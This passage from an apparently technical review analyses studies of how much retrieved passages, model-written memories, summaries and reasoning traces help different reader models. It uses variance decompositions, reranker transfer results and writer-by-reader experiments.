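The definition of usefulness causes a second problem. Llama can answer 36% of the questions without help, so its useful set for those questions is empty. Another reader given Llama's set presumably receives no passages for them, even when it can't answer without help. The accuracies fit this explanation well. For each reader in the table, the fewer questions another model can answer without help, the more that model's passages help the reader, so Qwen3-8B's passages help the others most and Llama's help them least. The same pattern holds for these three readers on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where Llama can answer 76% without help. Qwen3-8B scores only 74% there with Llama's passages, compared with 88% with all 20 results.

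This also weakens one of the two findings about model families. Zhang and colleagues report that the useful sets of Qwen3 models overlap more with each other than with Llama's, and that Qwen3 models do worse with Llama's passages than with those of another Qwen3 model. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the second result could be due to Llama answering more questions without passages. The Bing questions are a better test because all four models can answer a similar share of them without passages (17% to 21%). Llama's passages were still the worst for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 55.8% with Llama's passages and 60.7% with those of either of the other Qwen3 models. So there probably is a family effect, but related models may also be able to answer the same questions without passages, which would make their sets empty on the same questions. Comparing readers only on questions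 that none of them can answer without passages would settle this.

Readers may also differ in how easily they process a passage. Among the human-marked passages, those useful to a model had lower perplexity for that model than the rest, most clearly on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that usefulness depends on readability as well as content. The finding is only a correlation, and passages that are harder to predict may also state the answer less directly.

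Their results for known and unknown questions help to separate the effect of what a model already knows from the effect of how well it reads. On Natural Questions, adding the top 20 results corrected 43% of Llama's wrong answers and made 15% of its right answers wrong, compared with 49% and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Overall, Llama gained 21.9 points and Qwen3-8B gained 33.7. With Qwen3-8B's rates, Llama would have gained 26.4 points, so about 7 of the 12 points between them come from differences in what the two models knew beforehand.

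### Choosing passages without seeing the answer

In practice, nobody can test passages against the right answer before using them, so Zhang and colleagues asked each model to pick the passages that would be useful to it. In the most successful version, the model first drafts an answer from all 20 results and then selects from the whole list. The researchers told the model to look for information that is both relevant and new to it, so the criterion is usefulness to that particular reader.

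The models were not good at selecting the useful passages. Their selections had an F1 score of 50% to 54% against the true useful sets (F1 combines the share of selected passages that are useful and the share of useful passages that are selected). Ranking passages by how much attention the model gave them while answering did worse than keeping the search engine's order.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model's selections to the other models. On HotpotQA, where questions usually require facts from more than one document, the accuracies were:

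| Reader | Llama 3.1-8B's selections | Qwen3-8B's | Qwen3-14B's | Qwen3-32B's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.9% | 44.6% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

This table is almost perfectly additive. A selection effect plus a reader effect predicts every cell to within 0.2 points. Every reader does best with the passages selected by Qwen3-32B, and none does best with its own selections. Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure of current methods, which find passages that are useful in general rather than to a given model.

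On the Bing questions, however, the largest model's selections weren't the best for any of these three readers, although all the differences were about a point or less. An average over 5,600 HotpotQA questions could also hide a lot of interaction on individual questions, if the interaction favours one reader on some questions and another on others. The table does rule out a substantial advantage, averaged over questions, from letting a model select its own passages in this way.

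### Nine readers and eight passages per question

Zhou looked at individual questions. His panel had five hosted models (Qwen3.6-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6-Luna and K3) and four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that he ran locally. Half of the 100 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Each reader answered every question ten times, once without documents, once with all eight, and once with each of the eight removed. The score, from 0 to 1, was the word overlap between the reader's answer and an accepted one. Providing all eight documents raised the average score by 0.17 to 0.39, depending on the reader.

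Most single documents did not change a reader's score under this leave-one-out baseline. The share that did ranged from 13% for Qwen3.6-Flash to 37% for Llama 3.1-8B. When a document changed the score of at least one reader in a pair, it changed only one reader's score in 72.3% of cases.

The readers agree a good deal more than chance would predict about which documents matter. Documents moved both readers of a pair in 3,206 cases, compared with about 1,870 expected if the readers had responded independently. Among cases where a document moved at least one reader of the pair, the share involving only one has to be high when most effects are zero. It would have been about 85% under independence.

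The 33.3% rate of opposite signs (95% interval 28% to 38%) also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If two readers' signs were independent, they would be opposite in half of the cases when help and harm were equally common, and in 32% when 80% of effects were positive. Zhou's data appear closer to the first case. On half of the questions, a reader's selections contained an average of 1.08 helpful documents, while about two documents per question changed its score in either direction. If so, 33% suggests partial agreement between readers, though this calculation is rough.

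Noise explains little of the disagreement for at least one reader. Zhou accidentally ran everything twice with Qwen3.5-9B. In 109 cases, a document changed the reader's score in both runs, and in 107 of these the score moved in the same direction both times. Other readers were less consistent. In a separate experiment with three runs each, K3 and GPT-5.6-Luna were the least repeatable, and for one reader about two thirds of the effects on true-or-false claims changed between runs. K3's provider doesn't allow temperature 0. A single noise estimate for the panel would therefore be too high for some readers and too low for others.

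### What the shares of variance imply

Zhou divided the sum of squares of the 7,200 gains among readers, questions and the documents' positions in the search ranking:

| Source | Share |
|---|---:|
| Reader | 0.4% |
| Question | 6.0% |
| Position | 2.3% |
| Reader × question | 29.8% |
| Reader × position | 0.8% |
| Question × position | 23.7% |
| All three, plus noise | 37.1% |

The reader effect is tiny, so no reader gets much more than the others out of an average document. The readers also don't differ detectably in how much they benefit from highly ranked documents (reader × position, p = 0.08). Zhou regards the reader × question share, 29.8%, as the main evidence that usefulness depends on the reader. This share fell to 8.4% when he shuffled the readers at random.

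Some of that 29.8% may come from how the gains are computed. All eight gains for a reader and question start from the same full-context score and subtract the score with one document missing. If the reader happens to get the full-context answer wrong but gets the question right whenever any document is missing, all eight documents will appear harmful, and the deviation in that single answer will show up as reader × question interaction. The test doesn't rule this out, because it shuffles the readers separately for each document, which breaks up the shared score.

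The effect could be large. If every score deviated independently, and by the same typical amount, from what one would expect for the question and documents, reader × question would account for 9/16, or 56%, of the combined total for itself and the three-way term. It actually accounts for 45%. The interaction may still be more than noise, since a reader may give the same unusual answer every time, but it need not be a response to any particular document. Repeating the full-context run would show how much of it is chance.

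Zhou adds up the terms that involve the reader and gets 68.0%, which leaves 32.0% for the rest. He doesn't estimate how well the panel's average would carry over to new readers, but his shares are sufficient for a calculation. Treat the 800 combinations of question and document as 800 texts. Question, position and their interaction then make up the content sum of squares, 32.0 with 799 degrees of freedom. The interaction and noise together have 67.6 with 799 × 8 = 6,392. The mean squares are

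$$MS_c=\frac{32.0}{799}=0.04005,\qquad MS_{cr+e}=\frac{67.6}{6392}=0.01058,$$

and the content component is

$$\hat\sigma^2_c=\frac{0.04005-0.01058}{9}=0.00327.$$

Content therefore accounts for 0.00327 / (0.00327 + 0.01058), or about 24%, of the variance that remains after removing the reader effect. This share is also the generalizability coefficient for a single reader with one run. For the average of all nine readers, the coefficient is 0.74, and reaching 0.80 would take 13 readers.

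Readers differ a lot in which documents help them, so one reader's result is a poor predictor of whether a document will help another reader. The average of nine readers predicts this quite well, because most of the differences average out.

The calculation behind these figures treats the nine readers as a random sample, although the panel includes two Llama and two Qwen models. It also treats the 800 texts as independent, although groups of eight share a question and a full-context score. It counts all noise as disagreement between readers, so the single-reader coefficient is lower than it would be with repeated runs. The result applies to leave-one-out gains in lists of eight that Zhou had made sure contained supporting evidence.

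People who select documents usually compare those retrieved for the same question. The question and reader × question terms then cancel, along with any error in the shared full-context score. The remaining content terms total 26.0 with 700 degrees of freedom, while the interaction and noise total 37.9 with 5,600. The coefficient rises to 0.33 for one reader and 0.82 for nine, so the readers agree somewhat better about which document to choose than the overall shares suggest.

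### Are the differences stable from question to question?

An interaction is much more useful if it recurs across questions. To test whether it does, Zhou measured how similarly each pair of readers ranked a question's documents, and how often the two agreed on whether a document helped or harmed when it affected both. He then split the questions into random halves and correlated the pairs' similarity in one half with their similarity in the other. A high correlation means that readers who are alike on some questions are also alike on others.

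He repeated this with 13 readers on two more datasets, where readers saw one document at a time. RAMDocs has open questions with supporting, misleading and irrelevant documents. RAGuard has claims to judge as true or false, with documents from Reddit.

| Dataset | Rankings | Help or harm | Help or harm, if disagreement rates were stable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
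| RAMDocs | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| RAGuard | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The last column comes from simulations in which each pair of readers has a fixed rate of disagreement and the effects are as sparse as in the real data. Few documents affect both readers in a pair, so even perfectly stable readers wouldn't produce a correlation near 1.

Zhou concludes that similarity in ranking is stable everywhere, while similarity in help or harm is stable in fact-checking but much weaker for open questions. The ranking result also holds in a separate public dataset of seven models' preferred document sets, with a correlation of 0.79. The help-or-harm result for open questions is less secure. On RAMDocs, the correlation of 0.35 is barely below the 0.38 that stable readers would produce, and Zhou acknowledges that noise between runs could explain the difference. The evidence for instability comes mostly from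 the first dataset, where the correlation is 0.14. He estimates that removing noise would raise it to at most 0.24, but the noise estimate comes from the one reader he ran twice. One of his alternative simulations also puts the value for stable readers at only 0.26, which isn't significantly higher than 0.14.

The type of document seems to matter. On RAMDocs, the correlation for help or harm was 0.33 for supporting documents but about 0.1 for misleading and irrelevant ones. On RAGuard, it was 0.71 for misleading documents. This may be because RAGuard's true-or-false questions leave readers fewer ways to respond to bad evidence. Zhou tested this by giving the RAMDocs readers a choice between two answers. The correlation for misleading documents rose from 0.10 to 0.59, but he could measure it only when the correct answer was option A, and the overall increase could have been due to chance.

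Even the stable rankings don't show that readers agree, since two readers can differ reliably. They also don't show that one reader's selections will suit a similar reader. Zhou tested this on 50 of the questions by having each reader answer from the documents that each of the nine had found helpful. A reader's own documents beat the average of the others' by 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. But similarity between two readers, even when measured on the same questions, did not predict how much one lost by using the other's documents (a correlation of −0.27 between distance and loss, p = 0.26).

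The experiment left little for a measure of reader similarity to predict. Readers had so few helpful documents that Zhou filled the sets with other documents from the list, and nearly half of the pairs of readers ended up with identical sets for a question. The average loss or gain from swapping sets was 0.035, about the same as its standard error. The pattern of losses in one half of the questions didn't recur in the other, so no measure of similarity could have predicted it reliably. I think that this small, noisy experiment failed to find transferable structure, and that this isn't evidence that similar readers don't share useful documents.

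The size of the advantage is more informative. In both Zhou's study and that of Zhang and colleagues, the readers' sets were chosen on the questions used for scoring, which favored the readers. Yet Zhou's readers had an advantage of 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 to 20 points in the Natural Questions table. The studies differ in readers, scoring and baseline, but Zhou's readers also never received an empty set, so their smaller advantage is consistent with empty sets causing much of the larger gap.

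### When the reader can ask for more

In both studies, the experimenter decided what the readers saw. Many systems let the model search again if it judges the results inadequate, so changing the reader also changes the text.

*Wontopos Tablet 2* (Kim, 2026) reports results for a commercial memory system and was published by the company that sells it. Two readers answered the same 500 questions about long chat histories and could request up to three further batches of memories. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% and GPT-5.6-sol scored 93.7%. But Opus 5 requested more memories on 86% of the questions and read 21.2 on average, while GPT-5.6-sol requested more on 42% and read 14.9. Kim points out that the 2-point difference therefore can't be attributed to better reasoning over the same input.

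Opus 5 at a lower effort setting scored 93.8% from an average of 10.5 memories with requests switched off, and 95.0% from 19.6 with requests allowed. The difference is small and comes from single runs. On questions about something the user had mentioned in a single conversation, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 92.9% with requests allowed. Kim didn't test GPT-5.6-sol without requests, so the effect of the reader can't be separated from the effect of the extra text.

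Web search makes the problem worse, because each model also writes its own queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Models from the same platforms behaved differently when the researchers called them directly instead of through the companies' chat products, so the surrounding software is part of the reader here too.

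One partial remedy is to fix the number of searches. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, compared search methods with two models as readers. In one condition, the reader searched exactly one, two or three times and received five passages each time. In the other, it decided when to stop. Fixing the number of searches gives readers the same amount of text but not the same text, because they still write their own queries. Those queries can change which search method looks best. Simple keyword matching did poorly when scored on a single list of results for the original question, but became competitive once the reader could follow up with more specific queries.

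Whether this is a problem depends on the question. Someone choosing a model for a complete system wants to include the benefit of good requests, but measuring how much the passages themselves help requires every reader to see the same ones. A simple way to do this is to record everything each reader requested and give every record to every reader, so that the records become the texts in an ordinary crossed table. If Opus 5's record helps both readers more, it was better at asking. Scoring higher with either record would show that it made better use of the material. This would be easy in Kim's system, because a further request repeats the same search and leaves out the memories already returned, so two readers that make the same number of requests receive the same text.

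### Rerankers that serve several readers

A *reranker* reorders search results before a model reads them. Two studies found that a reranker trained on one reader's results also helps other readers, which suggests that a passage's usefulness is not mostly specific to each reader.

Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2026), in *LURE-RAG*, trained rerankers on how well Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered questions from each document. They then used the same rerankers with Phi-3 and with two models from other families. One reranker was a set of decision trees and the other was a small neural network. The table shows how many points of accuracy each one added over the original order, when a keyword search supplied ten documents and the reader saw the top five:

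| Reader | Natural Questions, trees | Natural Questions, neural | TriviaQA, trees | TriviaQA, neural |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3 (used for training) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The neural reranker added an average of 2.2 points both for Phi-3 and for the other two readers. The trees added 1.2 points for Phi-3 and 1.0 for the other two. The improvements are modest, but there is no sign that they are larger for the reader used in training.

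Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, trained rerankers by rewarding them for the quality of one fixed reader's answers. They report that the improvement carries over to other readers, including GPT-4o. The improvement with the usual reader was again small, with exact matches on HotpotQA rising by 0.1 to 1.4 points for three of their rerankers. The training also penalises a reranker for moving far from its original behaviour, which would limit how much it could adapt to one reader's peculiarities.

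These results are compatible with a single-reader coefficient of 0.24, because a reranker has to predict usefulness from features that apply to new questions. The tree-based version uses features such as document length, rare words and overlap with the question, and relies most on the search engine's own score. If a document helps Phi-3 because of a quirk of that document and question, the reranker cannot represent it. Over many training questions such quirks average out, as noise does, leaving mostly content that helps readers in general. Training on one reader would do more harm if that reader had a consistent preference across questions, such as for short documents, because the reranker would learn that too.

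Zhou offers a similar explanation, that much of the predictable part of usefulness comes from the question and the document. The additive HotpotQA table is consistent with this, since the selectors there also had to work without the right answer.

Chandra and colleagues didn't train a reranker on Llama's or Qwen's own results, so we don't know how much accuracy those readers lose by using Phi-3's reranker. The advantage of 0.031 that Zhou found for a reader's own documents suggests that the loss may be small, but his sets were mostly filler, which limited how much the sets could differ.

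## Experiments that cross model-written text with readers

Unlike search results, summaries, memory records and reasoning traces are written by a model, which may belong to the same family as the reader. The wording might then be more familiar to the reader, or the text might rely on assumptions that the reader shares. If so, a panel made up mostly of models from the writer's family would overstate how much the texts help other readers.

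When several writers each produce a text from the same source material, the content effect splits into effects of the source, the writer, and the interaction between them, since a writer may summarise one document well and another badly. The content-by-reader interaction splits in the same way, and its writer-by-reader part includes any preference readers have for text from their own model family.

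### The same-family advantage in a 2 × 2 design

Suppose families A and B each supply one writer and one reader. Write $y_{AB}$ for the score of reader B with writer A's text. The four scores give these contrasts:

$$\text{writer}=\tfrac12\big[(y_{AA}+y_{AB})-(y_{BA}+y_{BB})\big],$$

$$\text{reader}=\tfrac12\big[(y_{AA}+y_{BA})-(y_{AB}+y_{BB})\big],$$

$$\text{same family}=\tfrac12\big[(y_{AA}+y_{BB})-(y_{AB}+y_{BA})\big],$$

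$$\text{interaction}=y_{AA}-y_{AB}-y_{BA}+y_{BB}.$$

In a 2 × 2 design, the same-family advantage is exactly half of the interaction, so the design can't distinguish a family preference from any other interaction. In the *MemoryTax* scores for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 5.5, the interaction is 43 − 45 − 66 + 87 = 19 points, which gives a same-family advantage of 9.5. But GPT-4o-mini scored 23 points lower with its own memory store than with the one Opus 5.5 wrote. The advantage is positive only because Opus 5.5, the better reader, gained more from the better store (42 points).

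Using more model families makes it easier to separate a same-family effect from the rest of the writer-by-reader interaction. With $k$ families, the interaction has $(k-1)^2$ degrees of freedom, and the same-family contrast (matched pairs minus mismatched pairs) uses one of them. With two families, the interaction has only that one degree of freedom, but with four it has nine.

### One set of memories, two readers

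Yang and colleagues ran a 2 × 2 design in the agent-memory study that earlier sections cited for its noise and sign flips. Each memory comes from one page visit by a web agent. The writer sees only that visit, not the questions the memory might later help with, so it cannot simply copy the answer into the memory.

An *answer-bearing* screen selects the pairs of memories and questions worth testing. A memory is answer-bearing for a question if the benchmark's scorer would accept its text as containing the right answer and would accept at most eight of the roughly 1,000 memories for that website or domain. The controls pair the same memories with questions of the same kind that they don't answer. The filler records are the same with and without the memory, and come from episodes that contain no answer-bearing memories.

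With the full page text, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 46.0% on answer-bearing pairs and from 14.4% to 17.1% on controls. Averaged within memories, the gain was 0.33 larger on answer-bearing pairs than on controls, on a 0-to-1 scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). Since the screen looks for the answer, this mostly confirms that the method can detect an expected effect. A second screen had no access to the right answers, and on 32 pairs that only it selected, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 50.0%.

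Yang and colleagues then gave the same memories to a second reader, gemma-4-31B-it. Because scores had drifted between days, they ran both readers in one session. The answer-bearing contrast was +0.35 for gpt-oss-120b (0.22 to 0.48) and +0.60 for Gemma (0.48 to 0.71). Over all pairs, Gemma's average gain was 0.10 higher, but its accuracy without the memory was 0.07 lower. With the memory, it was only about 0.03 more accurate, so most of the reader effect comes from its lower starting point.

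The readers agreed less on individual pairs, with a Cohen's κ of 0.58 between their labels of helped, hurt or no change (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Of the 105 pairs where the memory changed at least one reader's score, it helped both readers in 55. They nearly always disagreed about whether a memory had an effect, rather than whether it helped or hurt. When both scores changed, they moved in opposite directions in only 3 of 58 pairs (5%), compared with 33% for Zhou's documents. This rate is low partly because the readers got few answers right without the memory, so it could rarely lower their scores.

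When gpt-oss-120b repeated its own runs on another day, its labels agreed with the originals at 0.78 if the memory was in the same place in the prompt, and at 0.65 if it had moved. Changing the reader gave a κ of 0.58, so it altered the labels only a little more than moving the memory did.

### What a text says and how it is written

The study also compared three versions of each memory. The raw version is the page text itself. The summary is free prose, and the structured version fills in fixed fields such as trigger, action, outcome and lesson. The raw text is around 30 times longer than the summaries, so Yang and colleagues also cut it down to several lengths without any model choosing what to keep. The table gives gpt-oss-120b's results on 135 answer-bearing pairs:

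| Version | Median tokens | Answer still present | Gain | Gain if present | Gain if lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw | 8,344 | 100% | 0.34 | 0.34 | – |
| Last 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 84% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Last 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 48% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| End of page, summary length | 282 | 29% | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Summary | 282 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Structured | 216 | 13% | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
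| Start of page, summary length | 282 | 1% | −0.02 | – | −0.02 |

Even a fragment of page text produces nearly the full gain if it contains the answer, but no version helps much without it. The summaries did no better than the last few lines of the page at the same length (a difference of 0.05 in favour of the page, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17).

Shorter memories also make the reader's prompt shorter, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with filler added to make every prompt the same length. Raw memories gained 0.35, summaries 0.04 and structured records 0.01. The difference therefore isn't due to prompt length.

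There is much less evidence about wording. On the pairs where the summary kept the answer, the summary gained 0.25 and the raw text gained 0.38. On the pairs where the structured record kept it, the record gained 0.00 and the raw text gained 0.18. These gaps could mean that rewriting makes an answer harder to use, but they come from only about 24 and 17 pairs. The record's fields were also meant for lessons about how to do things, so they suit factual questions badly. Paraphrases that all keep the answer would test wording more directly.

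### The writer-by-reader factorial

Yang and colleagues had both models write summaries and structured records, and both models read them. They estimated the writer, reader, same-family and interaction contrasts for each format, and all eight intervals included zero. They could exclude writer and same-family effects larger than 0.038. (Their advance plan gave the same-family effect as −½ of the interaction, a sign error that they corrected in the paper.)

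We can infer little from this null result about texts that help. The summaries and structured records had gains near zero, so a family match had almost no benefit to increase. The gpt-oss-120b summaries kept the answer in roughly 9% of all pairs, counting controls. If a family match matters only when the answer is there, and Gemma's summaries kept answers about as often, an average effect of 0.038 would allow an advantage of more than 0.4 in those pairs. Yang and colleagues point out that the same set-up detected a difference of 0.10 between readers, but that was with raw memories, which have no writer and so can't be in the factorial. The result also covers only one pair of families, because the experiment used two models.

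Log summaries are a better test because they do give readers useful information. *LogDx-CI* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed software builds, had two models summarise the logs of 35 failures and gave both sets of summaries to four readers. Haiku and Sonnet are both Anthropic models.

| Reader | Haiku's summaries | GPT-5-mini's summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
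| GPT-5-mini | 0.608 | 0.652 |
| Sonnet with tools | 0.690 | 0.749 |

GPT-5-mini's summaries won with three of the four readers, but one of those readers was GPT-5-mini itself. The cross-family summary therefore won with only two readers, not the three that the paper cites when it concludes that the result falsifies a same-family bias. The contrasts do support a milder version of that conclusion. For the two models that both wrote and read, GPT-5-mini's summaries scored 0.058 higher on average, and the same-family contrast was −0.01. With 35 cases, a complete reversal on a single case moves an average by 0.03, so the study could easily miss a modest family effect.

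In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a prompt. A second model saw only the labelled texts and wrote a new prompt to reproduce the labels. Over 55 criteria, the new prompt recovered 0.052 bits of information about the labels when the first model ran it, and 0.040 bits when the second model did. The second model therefore had no advantage in using its own prompt, but the comparison favours the first model because it also produced the original labels.

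In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), three models wrote memories of long conversations for four reader models. GPT-5.6 Luna's memory gave the highest overall accuracy with most of the readers, which suggests a writer effect. The readers differed in which questions they could answer from the same memory. Qwen 3.8 Flash was worse at questions about a single recorded fact and better at ones that required inference from the conversation. An overall score hides this kind of interaction, and in that benchmark it gives more weight to single-fact questions because they are much more common.

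In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a memory system should adapt what it stores to the model that reads it. In a pilot study, they gave the same context to between two and seven models, and the outputs diverged more as the number of models grew. They also rewrote the same core memory in several related ways, and the variants led to different answers across readers. These results show that writers and readers differ, but not that a reader does better with memory from its own family. A family match might matter more in their set-up than in the agent-memory study, because the writer is already working on the question, and its memory can contain conclusions that a related model may accept more readily.

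### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a reasoning model produces before its answer. Unlike the memory writer, the model that writes a trace always knows the question. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took traces from five models, had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer, and put each trace where another model's own reasoning would normally go.

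On 100 medical calculations based on patient notes, the percentages of right answers were:

| Trace from | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO-Qwen 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron | **14** | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | **24** | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | **43** | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | **38** | 37 |
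| DAPO-Qwen | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | **41** |

The table pairs every writer with every reader, so the variation in scores can be split into writer, reader and interaction effects. Writers account for 66% of the squared deviations among the 25 scores with a trace, readers for 20% and the interaction for 14%. The interaction is typically 4 points, while a single score from 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5, so much of the interaction could be noise. The models averaged 32.0% with their own traces (in bold) and 32.6% with the others', so there is no sign that models do best with their own reasoning. However, four of the five models are built on Qwen models, so 12 of the 20 pairs with a different writer and reader also consist of two Qwen-based models.

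The gains look very different from the scores. Every trace helped Nemotron, while all five writers' traces made GPT-OSS worse than it was with no trace. This reader effect comes largely from the no-trace scores.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Pal and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the readers gave the same answer, which they call consistency. On the medical questions, consistency rose from 25% without a trace to as much as 66% with a shared one. On a second task, inferring an instruction from examples, it rose from 54% to 62%.

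Some of this was agreement on the same wrong answer. This can happen when a text makes readers' scores more alike by lowering the higher ones. Three of the five readers scored 36% to 45% with no trace, but all five scored between 21% and 26% with OpenThinker's traces.

Training can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models on the medical questions, and gave the five readers each model's traces from before and after training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, consistency among the readers rose from 0.11 to 0.39, while the readers' accuracy stayed about the same (0.30 before and 0.29 after). For a Llama model, consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.44.

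The study also tested traces written by several models together, to avoid any one model's quirks. At each step, the generator models propose continuations of up to 15 tokens, and an evaluator model extends the text with the one it finds least surprising. These ensemble traces produced the most agreement, especially with GPT-OSS as the evaluator, but they were hardly more accurate. The three ensembles averaged 38% to 40% on the medical questions, compared with 39% for GPT-OSS's traces alone. The evaluator and generators were also among the five readers. Of the two readers that took no part in the best ensemble, Nemotron scored 39%, better than with any single model's trace, but OpenThinker scored 37%, compared with 44% with GPT-OSS's.

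Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated traces from two single models and two ensembles for clarity, ease of following and how confident they were that they had understood them. Traces that produced more agreement among the models got higher ratings, and agreement matched the ratings more closely than accuracy did, but this comparison has only four data points. Most participants lacked the medical expertise to solve problems with the traces, so the participants only judged them. They rated GPT-OSS's traces significantly less clear than DAPO-Qwen's, although the two were about equally useful to the models.

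### Stating the answer or helping to reach it

Deleting the final answer from a trace doesn't delete the steps that determine it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely by showing traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones, a tenth at a time. The reader either had to answer immediately from what it had seen (*forced-answer*) or could continue reasoning first (*free-continuation*).

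With complete traces, the readers almost matched the writers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME (a competition with integer answers), 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and 3.6 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). On AIME, the readers had scored 16% to 46% with their own reasoning, compared with 70% to 84% for the writers. Two of the four readers came from outside the Qwen family, so with gaps this small, any same-family effect must have been very small. A complete trace usually contains the answer, so these scores don't show that every reader could follow the reasoning.

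The partial traces show how often readers had simply found the answer in the text. Cheng and colleagues recorded the first point at which each reader got a problem right, and compared it with the point at which the trace first stated the right answer:

| | Right before the answer appeared: forced | Right before the answer appeared: free |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| ZebraLogic (complete answer) | 40.1% | 77.1% |

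On AIME, readers that had to answer at once nearly always needed the text to contain the answer. When they could continue freely, they usually reached the answer before the text stated it. ZebraLogic answers have many parts. When readers first succeeded, they had seen an average of 83% of those parts under forced answering and 38% with free continuation.

Counting first successes is generous because it includes lucky guesses that the reader later abandons. This matters most on MMLU-Pro, where 64% of first successes under forced answering came before the answer appeared, and where readers differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the trace. The 88% for AIME may also include problems that the reader could solve without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately examined 494 AIME cases in which the reader failed without a trace and then succeeded before the answer appeared. The trace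 had supplied an approach to the problem in 48% of these cases and a concrete intermediate result in 47%. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

The interaction for the same trace can be small or large depending on what readers are allowed to do with it. When readers were forced to answer on AIME, their accuracy curves almost overlapped because they were all extracting the same number. In the one AIME example the paper details, readers that could continue reached the answer at different points.

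Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement between readers could show that a partial trace was enough. On AIME, stopping as soon as two readers' forced answers matched gave accuracy 27 points below the writer's own. With four readers, the gap was 12 points. Requiring all four to give the same answer at two successive steps raised accuracy to 1.5 points above the writer's, but used 82% of the trace. In this setting, repeated agreement mostly reflected an answer already stated in the trace. The answer had appeared before 92% of the repeated agreements, compared with 67% of the one-step agreements.

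### Can weaker readers use a stronger model's traces?

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), weaker models solved problems that had been too hard for them once they saw as little as 20% of a stronger model's trace. The small Qwen3-0.6B could use traces from both Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, though transfer seemed better within the Qwen family. Results from a single reader can't show whether this is because Qwen3-32B is a better writer or a better match for that reader. Telling these apart would require also giving both writers' traces to a small reader from another family.

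*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares 12 writers on the same problems in mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic. The main readers were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which continued from partial traces of different lengths. *Transfer utility* is a reader's accuracy averaged over these lengths, so a trace scores well if it helps early. The study used only problems that all 12 writers had answered correctly, so a low score can't be due to a trace that reached the wrong answer, and a reader's accuracy without a trace cancels out when writers are compared.

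The two readers ranked the writers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Rankings from a third, somewhat stronger reader correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96, and rankings from a wider set of readers, including models related to the writers, correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93. These correlations are high for readers this different and point to a large writer effect, but they compare only rankings, so the size of each writer's advantage could still vary between readers. The rankings also stayed fairly similar when Roytburg and colleagues cut each trace just before the right answer first appeared (an average correlation of 0.84 with the original ranking), so early answers explain only some of the differences.

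Roytburg and colleagues claim that the best-performing models write some of the least useful traces, but their evidence much better supports the weaker claim that accurate models don't necessarily write useful ones. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, and ranked 11th for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.36. That interval is far too narrow to describe models in general. With 12 independent models, the interval around −0.39 would run from roughly −0.8 to +0.2, and the overall ranks in the paper's table give a correlation of only −0.17.

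Length predicts transfer utility better, with a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B writes compactly and may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. However, 20% of a long trace is also more text than 20% of a short one. After adjusting for length, the ranking of writers still correlated at 0.73 with the original ranking.

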